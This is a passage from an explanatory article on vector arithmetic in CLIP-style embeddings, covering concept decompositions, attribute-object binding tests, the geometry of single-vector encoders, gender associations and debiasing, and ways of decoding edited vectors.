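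GRACE's loss doesn't solve the problem of the yellow plums, because the lists "yellow, fruit" and "lemon, banana" give the same vector and therefore the same similarities to every other image. GRACE's first step would also favour "lemon" and "banana", whose cosines with the photograph are 0.99, compared with 0.71 for "yellow" and "fruit".

### Do interventions and human labels settle it?

Supporters of these methods can reply that a list is useful if changing it has the expected effect. Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in lists for photographs of celebrities. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell from 97% to 96%. On the Waterbirds dataset, removing words such as "forest" and "bamboo" from a classifier raised its accuracy on waterbirds with land backgrounds from 48% to 60%.

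These tests can favour one list over another. For the plums, deleting "yellow" from the first list removes the colour and leaves the fruit, which no deletion from the second list does. But the researchers classified from the edited list, so the tests show only that the weight on "glasses" tracks whether the image contains glasses. They don't show that CLIP's encoder built the embedding from a "glasses" part.

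Peirone and colleagues also deleted words from the lists. In their examples, the similarity between two videos then fell sharply with SpLiCE but hardly changed with GRACE. They present this as robustness, but it could equally mean that GRACE spreads a concept over several related words, so deleting one removes little. They don't claim a causal link between the lists and the model's behaviour.

Researchers can also check these methods against human judgment. In Bhalla and colleagues' user study, people rated SpLiCE's lists as more relevant to the images and more informative than those from two other methods. Rocchi and colleagues suggest testing whether a few learned directions can add up to the direction for a human-labelled concept. They call this a partial check because human labels cover only some of what a model might represent.

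Task accuracy is a poorer substitute for such checks. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) examines classifiers that score an image on named concepts, then predict its class from those scores. The researchers replaced every concept name with a meaningless phrase such as "bird pizza". One existing method still classified images correctly from only one or two of these concepts, because its labelling procedure had leaked information about the class into the concept scores.

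## Can a sum record which attribute belongs to which object?

Addition gives the same result in any order. If the embedding of a scene were just the sum of vectors for everything in it, then

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere

and a red cube beside a blue sphere would have the same embedding as a blue cube beside a red sphere. Recording which attribute goes with which object is known as *binding*. A model that registers the attributes and objects but not the pairings treats its input as a *bag of words*, or a bag of concepts if the input is an image.

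The blue car query has this problem when the photograph contains a second vehicle. Suppose a blue car is beside a blue bus. In a pure sum, subtracting "blue" and adding "red" gives red + blue + car + bus. This result fits a red car beside a blue bus and a blue car beside a red bus equally well, because the edit doesn't specify which vehicle should become red.

Relations and word order pose the same problem. "A cube behind a sphere" and "a sphere behind a cube" contain the same words, so the sums of their word vectors are equal. This may be one reason SIMAT's searches often found the right object in the wrong relation. The additive decompositions of single objects avoid this problem. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their description of each image, a list of attribute values, doesn't capture which attributes belong to which object.

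### Tests with swapped pairs

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP on computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. CLIP picked the right label out of five for 92% of images with one object and 31% of images with two.

For a red cube beside a yellow sphere, the wrong labels included "red sphere" and "yellow cube". A model that recognised both colours and both shapes, but not which colour went with which shape, would have to guess among three labels and be right a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's 31%. CLIP chose the right label only 7% of the time when that label was "brown cube" or "green cylinder", so it also seems to prefer some labels for reasons unrelated to the pairing.

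In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced ARO, a test that uses real photographs. The model has to choose the correct caption over one with its attributes, relations or word order rearranged. CLIP scores 63% on both attributes and relations, where guessing would give 50%. NegCLIP, a version they trained further with rearranged captions as wrong answers, scores 71% on attributes and 81% on relations. But tests of this kind can be too easy. Lewis and colleagues point out that a model can reject a caption such as "the grass eating a horse" without looking at the image.

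Contrastive training rarely requires CLIP to record which attribute belongs to which object. A batch of random web images will rarely contain both a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere, so a model can usually find the right caption from the words it contains, regardless of how they are combined. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same argument about negation, since captions seldom mention what a picture lacks. It notes that the failure on negation persists in larger CLIP and SigLIP models.

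### Each embedding contains the pairing

These tests all compare an image with a caption. CLIP could fail them because its embeddings don't record which attribute belongs to which object, or because its image and text embeddings record this in different ways. To distinguish these explanations, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear probes on image embeddings alone and on text embeddings alone in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. The probes had to identify an attribute of a given object in a two-object scene, such as the colour of the cube.

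| Scenes | CLIP: right caption over swapped one | Probe on images | Probe on captions | Right caption after a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 53% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes not tied to position) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Guessing would give 50% in the caption tests and between 12% and 25% in the probe tests. So CLIP is near chance at matching attribute-object pairings across images and captions, although a linear probe can recover the pairings from either the image embedding or the caption embedding.

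For the last column, Koishigarina and colleagues left both encoders unchanged and learned one matrix A, which multiplies the text embedding before the comparison:

score = image · (A text)

The linear map A, which is applied to the caption embeddings, was trained using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. A linear map can't add information, so the caption embeddings must already have contained which attribute belonged to which object. The image and text encoders had recorded this in different directions. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the caption probes rose from 0.09–0.20 before the map to 0.65–0.78 after it.

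A map trained on COCO raised accuracy on ARO's photographs from 63% to 82% for relations, but only from 63% to 69% for attributes. It also made CLIP slightly worse at ordinary classification.

It is less clear how much of the pairing information comes from training. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained new encoders only to detect which attributes were present, not which object had them. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for captions. Guessing from the two colours in a scene alone would give about 50%, so the encoders had kept some pairing information that their training did not require.

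A harder test gives better evidence that training makes a difference. Each image was full of, for example, green spheres and red cubes, and the probe had to detect whether there was also one red sphere. The same colours and shapes were present either way. A linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings was right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while a probe on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance.

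Identifying every pairing in a crowded scene is harder. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made images with 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. Knowing which colours and shapes were present still left about 33 bits of uncertainty about the combinations, and they measured how much of that uncertainty a probe could resolve. DINOv2 produces a vector for each small patch of an image and one summary vector for the whole image.

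| What the probe used | Pairing information recovered |
|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear probe | 0.8% |
| Summary vector, quadratic probe | 37.9% |
| Summary vector, four-layer network | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors, attention probe | 94.1% |

The patch vectors retain nearly all of the pairing information, so most of the loss seems to come from reducing the image to one vector. A linear probe can't read most of the pairing information that remains in the summary vector, because it can't multiply the embedding's coordinates by each other as a quadratic probe can. Ordinary retrieval can't use this information either, because comparing an image with a fixed text vector only takes a weighted sum of the image's coordinates.

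Huang and colleagues also applied the measure to CLIP, joining its summary vector to the average of its patch vectors. They recovered 40% to 46% of the pairing information for two sets of real photographs, compared with 48% for coloured shapes.

### Adding whole objects

If CLIP's embeddings are roughly additive, how can they contain the pairing at all? In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh propose that the sum has two levels. With square brackets for the vector of a whole object, these are

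scene ≈ [red cube] + [blue sphere]

[red cube] ≈ red + cube

The sum of whole objects can record the pairing, provided that the second approximation isn't exact. To see why, take the difference between the two scenes:

([red cube] + [blue sphere]) − ([blue cube] + [red sphere])

This difference is four times the interaction component of a two-by-two grid of colours and objects. In the earlier invented grid, the red car was at (7, 7), the blue bus at (1, 3), the blue car at (7, 1) and the red bus at (1, 5). A red car and a blue bus therefore sum to (8, 10), while a blue car and a red bus sum to (8, 6). The difference is (0, 4), which is four times the interaction of (0, 1).

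If the step from blue to red were exactly the same for cars and buses, a red car and a blue bus would have the same sum as a blue car and a red bus. The parallelogram that makes the blue car query work for one object would therefore erase the pairing of colours and objects when a scene is a sum of several. A sum can record that pairing only because the step differs between objects, a difference that the single-object decomposition counts as error.

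Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh estimated the vector for an object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, and did the same for each attribute. Their main image set, PUG:SPARE, has 7,392 computer-generated scenes, each with two animals drawn from 8 species and 12 colours. The table gives the share of the variance that each kind of sum explains. The main figures are based on separate averages for each position in the scene, and the figures in brackets are based on averages taken regardless of position.

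| Encoder | Sum of whole objects | Sum of attributes |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, images | 84% (75%) | 71% (30%) |
| Untrained, images | 53% (47%) | 34% (14%) |
| CLIP, captions | 92% (90%) | 84% (83%) |
| Untrained, captions | 69% (47%) | 56% (39%) |

An untrained image encoder already reaches 53% with whole objects, so only part of CLIP's 84% is due to training.

The 71% for attributes also needs careful interpretation, because it uses separate averages for each position. These give a sum like "red on the left" + "cube on the left" + "blue on the right" + "sphere on the right", which, unlike a pure bag of attributes, changes if the colours trade places. But a linear probe still can't recover the pairing from this sum when either object can be on either side. A red cube and a blue sphere can be arranged in two ways, and so can a blue cube and a red sphere. For both pairings, adding the two arrangements'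 embeddings built this way gives the same total, with every colour and every shape once on each side, so a weighted sum of coordinates can't score both arrangements of one pairing above both arrangements of the other. The high probe accuracy on PUG:SPARE must therefore come from something beyond attributes and positions, such as the interactions in the whole-object vectors.

### Swapping and removing objects

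Whole-object vectors allow a version of the blue car query that does specify which object to change:

edited scene = scene − [blue cube] + [red cube]

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh searched for the scene nearest to the result. For CLEVR, the gallery held 576 scenes covering every pair of objects in 8 colours and 3 shapes, so it contained many near misses. The search also didn't exclude the original scene. These are the results for CLIP:

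| Source of the object vectors | Objects share no attribute | Objects share a colour or shape |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over two-object scenes | 100% | 38% |
| Images of single objects | 97% | 8% |

The 97% result is the more convincing of the two successes because its vectors came from images outside the gallery. The other result used averages over two-object scenes, so the target scene contributed slightly to the vector for the new object.

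But the arithmetic often fails when the two objects share a feature, such as a red cube beside a red sphere. The researchers suggest that the vectors of similar objects overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other. A smaller scaling factor often helped. A larger CLIP model did no better, with 10% and 5% in the last column.

The method also needs images of every object it handles and never uses a text vector, so its success doesn't show that adding the text vector for "red" to the embedding of an image of two objects would work.

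In another test, the researchers subtracted either the attribute vectors or the whole-object vectors from each scene, then trained new probes on what was left. A probe counted as correct only if it ranked everything present above everything absent.

| Image encoder | Removed | Attributes decoded | Objects decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| CLIP | Attribute vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 |
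| CLIP | Object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Untrained | Nothing | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Untrained | Attribute vectors | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Untrained | Object vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Removing randomly chosen attribute or object vectors instead did far less damage. An appendix to the paper gives lower object scores for CLIP (0.88 before removing the attribute vectors and 0.73 after), but the pattern is the same.

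After the average for each attribute is subtracted from CLIP's embeddings, a probe can still identify whole objects but can no longer identify attributes separately. The untrained encoder shows the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence that CLIP learned this structure. In either encoder, the subtraction removes most of what a linear probe for an attribute relies on. The effect of training shows in CLIP's higher scores than the untrained encoder's before anything is subtracted.

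### Pairs the model can't work out

A rule could determine the vector for a whole object, such as a purple cube, from the vectors for "purple" and "cube". Or the vector could be specific to that combination, so that the model has to learn each combination's vector separately.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its attributes, such as "red, cube, blue, sphere". They kept some objects out of the training scenes and tested the networks on scenes containing only those objects. Probes on the predicted image embeddings identified attributes with 97% accuracy but whole objects with only 17%. For captions, the figures were 100% and 21%. These were the best results over many network sizes, and methods based on decision trees did worse.

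The researchers conclude that CLIP's rule for combining attributes is complicated and differs from one combination to another, and they suggest that this is why images and captions don't match. Two encoders that followed the same simple rule would agree even on new combinations, but if each has its own way of representing a purple cube, nothing makes them agree unless training compares them on purple cubes.

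The linear map that recovered the pairing doesn't settle this question. Koishigarina and colleagues note that their test measures only binding, while the test by Lewis and colleagues also measures generalisation to new combinations.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh then trained dual encoders from scratch, with about 20 million parameters in each encoder. One encoder received a scene of up to two objects as a string of symbols, and the other received a single object or attribute to search for. All objects in the test scenes were new combinations of attributes seen in training.

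These models did learn to bind. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half of them in training to identify new ones accurately, but about 30% was enough when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest setting, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training went from 30% to 40%. Models given pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders instead of symbols behaved similarly.

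So a dual encoder with one vector per input can bind attributes to objects it has never seen. But the wrong answers in its training included objects made by swapping attributes between the two objects in the scene. CLIP's random batches rarely contain such close alternatives, so more web data of the same kind might not have the same effect.

The comparison with CLIP is also uneven. PUG:SPARE has only 96 possible animals and CLEVR has 24 possible objects, while the smallest of the new settings had 400. With fewer combinations, a network has fewer examples from which to discover a rule, which may explain some of CLIP's poor result.

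### Why a product separates the scenes

The models that generalised followed a fairly simple rule, which involved multiplying vectors. A toy example shows how this helps. Let

red = (1, 1), blue = (−1, −1), cube = (1, 0), sphere = (0, 1)

and multiply vectors one coordinate at a time. A red cube is then (1 × 1, 1 × 0) = (1, 0), and a blue sphere is (−1 × 0, −1 × 1) = (0, −1).

| Scene | Add all four vectors | Multiply within each object, then add |
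|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | (1, 1) | (1, 0) + (0, −1) = (1, −1) |
| Blue cube, red sphere | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1) |

Adding all four vectors gives the same result for both scenes. If each colour vector is first multiplied by its object's vector and the products are then added, the vectors for the two scenes point in opposite directions. The first coordinate holds the cube's colour and the second holds the sphere's, so a linear probe can read either one. This method also gives a vector for a green cube without any training image of one, as long as the model has vectors for "green" and "cube".

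Multiplication works here because it groups each object's attributes before the objects are added. Multiplying all four vectors would fail in the same way as adding them, since the order of multiplication doesn't matter either.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh compared three formulas for predicting the embeddings of their new models. A plain sum of attributes recovered the attributes but not the objects. Adding a product for each object, as in the toy example, made it possible to recover unseen objects. The best formula added one product across the whole scene, with different vectors for the first object's attributes and the second's, which records which attributes belong to the same object.

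Across about 500 models, the ones this last formula fitted better also tended to generalise better. The formula failed on CLIP and DINOv2, where it recovered attributes but almost no unseen objects.

Multiplication in one encoder is not enough. Lewis and colleagues had already replaced CLIP's text encoder with one that multiplied word vectors, and trained it to match CLIP's image embeddings. On two-object scenes, its accuracy was 87% for combinations in its training set and 0.1% for new ones. They had only 24 combinations, 14 of them in training, and left the image encoder unchanged. If CLIP's image embeddings don't follow a multiplicative rule, multiplicative caption embeddings can't match them on new combinations.

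### Does the geometry make binding impossible?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that training can't fix the problem. If a model gives each image and each text one vector of length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity, they argue, it can't represent the basic content of images correctly and also handle binding, spatial relations or negation.

Their argument about binding has two steps. An image of a cube and a sphere should be close to the vectors for "cube" and "sphere" and far from those for all other objects. The vector that does this best is the sum of the two object vectors, rescaled to length 1. Next, a red cube should stay close to other cubes but also be closer than they are to the text "red". Kang and colleagues therefore write

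[red cube] = (1 − δ) cube + p "red"

where δ is small and p is the same for cubes and spheres. Adding the objects then gives the equation at the start of this section, in which both pairings have the same embedding.

The conclusion depends on "red" adding exactly the same vector to every object, an assumption that Kang and colleagues themselves call strong. Their stated requirements are weaker, namely that some similarities be higher than others and that the two scenes have a cosine below 1.

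A space with a small extra part for each combination can meet these requirements. Suppose that

[red cube] = cube + 0.1 red + 0.1 extra

where "extra" is a direction used only for red cubes, every direction is perpendicular to the others, and the result is rescaled to length 1. Other objects follow the same pattern. Red cubes are still close to other cubes and closer to "red" than blue cubes are. But the two scenes now have a cosine of about 0.99 instead of 1, so a caption with the right pairing can score slightly higher than the swapped one.

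Kang and colleagues added random noise to the vectors and found that the scenes' cosine similarity stayed near 1. But a linear map can amplify a small difference if it is consistent. Kang and colleagues write that retraining, fine-tuning or re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't provide the missing properties, yet the map that Koishigarina and colleagues trained is a re-projection, and it raised accuracy on CLEVR from 58% to 95%.

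The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues require "not chair" to be far from "chair", and closer to "not penguin" than "chair" is to "penguin". They calculate that the best vector for "not chair" is the exact opposite of "chair", which breaks the second requirement. But both requirements hold if every negated text also shares a "not" direction, so that "not chair" is (not − chair)/√2. Its cosine is then −0.71 with "chair" and 0.5 with "not penguin".

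The impossibility result applies to strictly additive spaces, not to every space with one vector per input. It still helps explain why such a space would fail at binding. CLIP's space isn't strictly additive, but its departures from additivity don't match well between images and captions.

Most of the evidence against the impossibility claim comes from synthetic scenes with a short list of colours and shapes. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh say they know of no real-world dataset with all the combinations their analysis needs. They also tried 625 more natural-looking scenes from an image generator, with objects such as a striped mug beside a floral backpack. Swapping one object for another found the right scene 68% of the time, compared with 0.16% for guessing. These experiments concern attributes, so they don't show how well a single vector can record spatial relations.

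For spatial relations, keeping more than one vector has worked better in practice. Kang and colleagues compared every patch of an image with every word of the caption, and trained a small network to score the resulting grid of cosine similarities. This raised accuracy from 30.5% to 63.7% on a four-choice test of spatial relations, and from 20.2% to 39.9% on CLEVR scenes that test binding, where guessing would give 25%. When they kept CLIP's single vectors and fine-tuned the model on their synthetic training data, it scored 25.5% on the spatial test, which is near chance.

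## What else does an attribute direction carry, and does the model use it?

The label on a difference vector names only the attribute the researcher meant to change. If someone subtracts the average embedding of photographs of men from that of photographs of women, the result contains every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to gender.

For example, suppose that embeddings are exactly additive, and that 60% of the women and 10% of the men in the photographs have long hair. Then

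average woman − average man = gender step + 0.5 × hair step

where the hair step leads from short hair to long hair. Adding this vector to a photograph of a short-haired man also moves it halfway to long hair. Averaging over a balanced grid, as Trager and colleagues did for ideal words, would remove the hair step, but only if the grid includes hair length.

The text difference "woman" − "man" has the same problem if photographs captioned "woman" show long hair more often than those captioned "man".

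### Associations from the training data

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured how closely CLIP's associations follow its training data. They used classifiers to label the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, a set of image-text pairs that several open versions of CLIP learned from. For each of 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share that show women.

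Their measure of CLIP's association for a word c is

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean cosine of } c \text{ with images of women} - \text{mean cosine of } c \text{ with images of men}}{\text{standard deviation of the cosines}}$$

The embeddings have length 1, so the numerator is the dot product of c with "average woman − average man". The score therefore measures how much of each social category this difference vector carries.

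A linear fit from the share of women in the data to CLIP's score explained 57% to 71% of the variance across words. The fit was best when the images of women and men came from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, the fit explained 63% and 64% of the variance.

These percentages measure how well the data predict the direction of each word's association. They would be just as high if CLIP doubled every association in its training data, so they don't rule out amplification. The gender labels are also entangled with clothing, because the classifier sometimes used it to infer the gender of a mostly hidden person.

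Photographs of people at work contain many such cues. *Debiasing CLIP* (2025) reports that the encoder of a smaller CLIP model often recognised occupations from objects, such as a helmet and a work plan for a civil engineer. For a receptionist, it relied on a desk with a computer, so a "receptionist" vector may also add a desk.

One association can also hide another. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tested whether generated videos of doctors were closer to videos of men or of women. The difference was −0.04 standard deviations. When the comparison videos showed male and female doctors instead, the difference rose above 0.8, which is usually considered large. The paper attributes the smaller result to gendered work clothes masking the association.

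### Can analogies reveal bias?

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, is a famous attempt to find such associations with vector arithmetic. Its title comes from adding and subtracting word2vec vectors that Google trained on news articles. The researchers asked people to sort analogies into stereotypes, such as "doctor is to man as nurse is to woman", and appropriate ones, such as "king is to man as queen is to woman".

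Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, showed that the rules of the search produced some of the best-known results. The usual code can't return a word from the question, so "doctor" is not a possible answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?". They repeated three questions with and without this rule:

| Question | Question's words excluded | Question's words allowed |
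|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to… | gynecologist | doctor |
| He is to doctor as she is to… | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to… | homemaker | computer programmer |

Bolukbasi and colleagues had also used a second formula to search for pairs of words whose difference is parallel to a gender difference. It requires the two words to be fairly close together, and they searched only the 50,000 most frequent words. When Nissim and colleagues varied these two limits, the female counterpart of "doctor" varied among "doctors", "nurse", "midwife" and "gynecologist". With the original settings it was "midwife", partly because "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent word, was excluded.

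"Gynecologist" is also hard to interpret as a stereotype. The step from "man" to "woman" may have changed who the patient is rather than who the doctor is. In the same vectors, "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" gives "veterinarian", a doctor who treats dogs.

Researchers also have freedom in choosing what to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a paper in which researchers accidentally reversed a query about race and crime, and still found an answer that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for. In a later version of that paper, one reported word ranked 7,172nd on average among the possible answers.

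The vectors may still be biased despite these results, and Nissim and colleagues say that word embeddings encode human biases. When "doctor" comes first, it may only mean that the gender step is too small to reach another word, as happens with most analogies when the question's own words are allowed as answers. Measuring the association directly is more informative. Caliskan and co-authors did this for occupations in 2017 and found that the gender associations of the word vectors correlated with the share of women who held those jobs.

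### What remains after removing the direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues defined a word's gender bias as its dot product with "he" − "she", and proposed removing the bias by subtracting that part of the vector. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, each word vector w that should be neutral becomes

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Every neutral word then has a dot product of exactly 0 with g. But for two such words, w and v,

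w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g)

If two words each have a dot product of 0.2 with g, removing g from both lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" is then no longer closer to "she" than to "he" along this direction, but it remains close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much this leaves behind. They took the 500 words that originally leaned most female and the 500 that leaned most male, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and used an algorithm to split them into two clusters. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly leaning words to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. They ran both tests on Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and on a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

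| Word vectors | Clusters match original leaning | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| word2vec, gender direction removed | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GloVe, gender coordinate dropped | 85.6% | 96.53% |

The classifier may have relied on topics. The strongest female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the male-leaning ones included "rookie" and "training camp", so a classifier could do well by separating clothing and parenthood from sport. The test also used only words with a strong leaning. Gonen and Goldberg still worry about this kind of information, because a program that screens job applications could use it to favour men without using the gender direction. They conclude that the direction can measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

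There is similar evidence for image embeddings. After Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh removed the attribute vectors from CLIP's scene embeddings, a probe could still identify whole coloured objects, and therefore their colours. Trager and colleagues reduced CLIP's worst errors on hair colour by averaging over gender, but they didn't test whether gender could still be recovered.

### Drawing the edited vector

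We can also find out what an edited vector contains by turning it into a picture. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the system behind OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Its *decoder* is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image that fits a given CLIP image embedding.

To edit a photograph, they embed a caption of the current image and a caption of the desired one, such as "a photo of a landscape in winter" and "a photo of a landscape in fall". The *text diff* is the difference between the two, scaled to length 1:

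text diff = (new caption − old caption) / ‖new caption − old caption‖

They then rotate the image embedding towards the text diff, typically by at most 25% to 50% of the angle between them. If the two vectors are perpendicular, this points in the same direction as

image + λ × text diff

with λ = tan(22.5°), or about 0.41, for a quarter of the way and λ = 1 for half of it. So a text diff is close to the blue car query, except that a decoder draws the result.

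Their examples include turning an adult lion into a cub and a Victorian house into a modern one. They give no success rate. They also report that the edits worked well with "a photo" as the old caption, or with no old caption, so the pictures are weak evidence that subtracting the old attribute matters.

When an edit changes the house in a picture but not the garden, the decoder's starting noise, rather than the embedding, may have preserved the garden. Ramesh and colleagues work out the noise from which the decoder would reproduce the original photograph, and reuse it for the edit. They describe this noise as holding all the information the decoder needs beyond the embedding.

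A better test of what an embedding contains is to generate several pictures from it while varying the randomness. In the examples in "Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents", a clock in a painting appeared every time, while less essential details changed. Features that never change probably come from the embedding, but they could also come from the decoder's training. If nearly all the boats in its training images were on water, the decoder will tend to draw water under a boat whether or not the embedding specifies any.

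The decoder can also make reasonable pictures from vectors unlike those it trained on. Ramesh and colleagues gave a decoder text embeddings in place of image embeddings, and it still produced recognisable pictures. They were clearly worse, with an FID (a measure of how much generated images differ from real ones) of 16.55, compared with 7.99 when a second network first predicted an image embedding from the caption. A convincing picture therefore doesn't show that the edited vector lies among real image embeddings.

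A fair test for the blue car would be to generate many pictures from the edited vector, each with fresh noise, and count the red cars. The same count would be needed for the unedited vector, and for the unedited vector plus a random vector of the same length as the edit.

### Describing the edited vector in words

A language model can turn the vector into a caption instead. In *ZeroCap* (2022), Tewel, Shalev and colleagues combined CLIP with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, without training either further. GPT-2 starts from a phrase such as "Image of a" and proposes next words. CLIP embeds each continuation and compares it with the target vector. The system then adjusts GPT-2's stored record of the sentence to make words that match better more likely, while a second term keeps the probabilities close to GPT-2's own.

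The target can be any sum of embeddings. For example, the embedding of a breakfast photograph, plus that of the text "image of a night" and minus that of "image of a day", produced the caption "Nighttime dinner scene".

This might mean that the edited vector encodes dinner, or that it encodes only a meal and darkness and GPT-2 supplied the usual word for a meal at night. To tell which, one could skip GPT-2 and compare the vector with fixed captions such as "breakfast at night" and "dinner at night". If the vector matches both about equally, the word "dinner" came from GPT-2.

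Tewel and colleagues also built a test with 320 relations, such as the one between a food and its country. For example, given the step from sushi to Japan, the system had to get from a pizza to Italy. The right word was among the first five words of the caption about 30% of the time. Some mistakes were near misses, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia, and others were stock phrases like "flickr image".

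The paper doesn't report captions generated without the relation step. A photograph of a pizza alone might lead GPT-2 to mention Italy, so it is unclear how much the step contributed to the caption. GPT-2 also always writes something, even when the vector has no clear meaning. The step from a skateboard to a skateboard tournament gave "The event", but the reverse step gave "schematic fossil view".

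### Identical matches, different angles

Many of these measurements depend on angles between two images or between two texts, but CLIP's loss contains only dot products between an image and a text. Suppose we multiply every image vector x by an invertible matrix A, and every text vector y by its inverse transpose, A⁻ᵀ. Then

$$(Ax)^{\top}(A^{-\top}y) = x^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}y = x^{\top}y$$

Every dot product between an image and a text is the same as before, but the angles and lengths within each group can change. In this two-dimensional example, A doubles the second coordinate of each image, and A⁻ᵀ halves the second coordinate of each text:

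| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Image of a red car | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Image of a blue car | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Text "red car" | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Text "blue car" | (1, −1) | (1, −0.5) |
| Dot product, image and its own text | 2 | 2 |
| Dot product, image and the other text | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between the two images | 0 | −0.6 |
| Cosine between the two texts | 0 | 0.6 |
| Image of the blue car + "red car" − "blue car" | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

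The last row shows the blue car query with λ = 1. Before the change, the query matches the red car exactly. Afterwards, it is closer to the blue car it started from (cosine 0.95) than to the red car (−0.32), and it is closer to the red car only when λ is above 2. Two models could therefore match images to captions identically and still give different answers to the same query.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by which changes of this kind leave them unchanged. An exact parallelogram among image embeddings remains a parallelogram after multiplication by A, because if the step from a blue car to a red car equals the step from a blue mug to a red mug, the two steps are still equal afterward. Cosines stay the same only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

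They also point out that if an invertible matrix A is applied to all the image vectors, a step between two images changes by A, but the weights of a linear probe must change by A⁻ᵀ to give the same outputs. CLIP's text vectors must also change by A⁻ᵀ to keep their dot products with the images the same. So "red" − "blue" in text acts as a probe that measures how red an image is, and the dot products don't guarantee that adding it to an image's vector gives the vector of a redder image. This may be one reason why text differences work less well on images than on captions.

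However, CLIP's vectors all have length 1, and most matrices would change that. If the embeddings point in enough different directions, only rotations and reflections keep every length the same, and these also preserve all angles. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that separately trained models, such as OpenAI's CLIP and a version trained on LAION's data, differ by roughly a rotation or reflection. After subtracting the average embeddings, they fitted a single rotation or reflection on images alone, and it roughly aligned both the images and the texts of the two models.

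That makes angles in CLIP more meaningful than the two-dimensional example suggests. But the alignment is approximate, and Gupta and colleagues found that image-text similarities agreed across models much better than similarities within one modality did. A more basic reply is that training produces one particular set of vectors, whose angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers who claim more should show that the angles are stable across training runs.

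### Choosing an inner product

Language models have the same freedom, and their vectors usually aren't restricted to length 1. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the model's last step, where the next word's probability depends on the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. For any invertible matrix A, multiplying the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ and the word vectors by A leaves every probability unchanged, so training can't determine the angles between vectors.

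They propose choosing the angles by meaning. Concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as English or French and male or female, should be perpendicular. An inner product with this property is a *causal inner product*. Under further assumptions, including that such concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

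where u and v are differences between word vectors and Cov(γ) is the covariance of all the word vectors. Multiplying the word vectors by A turns the covariance into A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the extra factors cancel:

$$(Au)^{\top}\left(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^{\top}\right)^{-1}(Av) = u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v$$

The result is therefore the same for every version of the model. It also connects the two kinds of direction, because multiplying a concept's word difference by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the vector to add to a context to change that concept. Park and colleagues note that their assumptions allow many causal inner products and that they had no principle for choosing this one.

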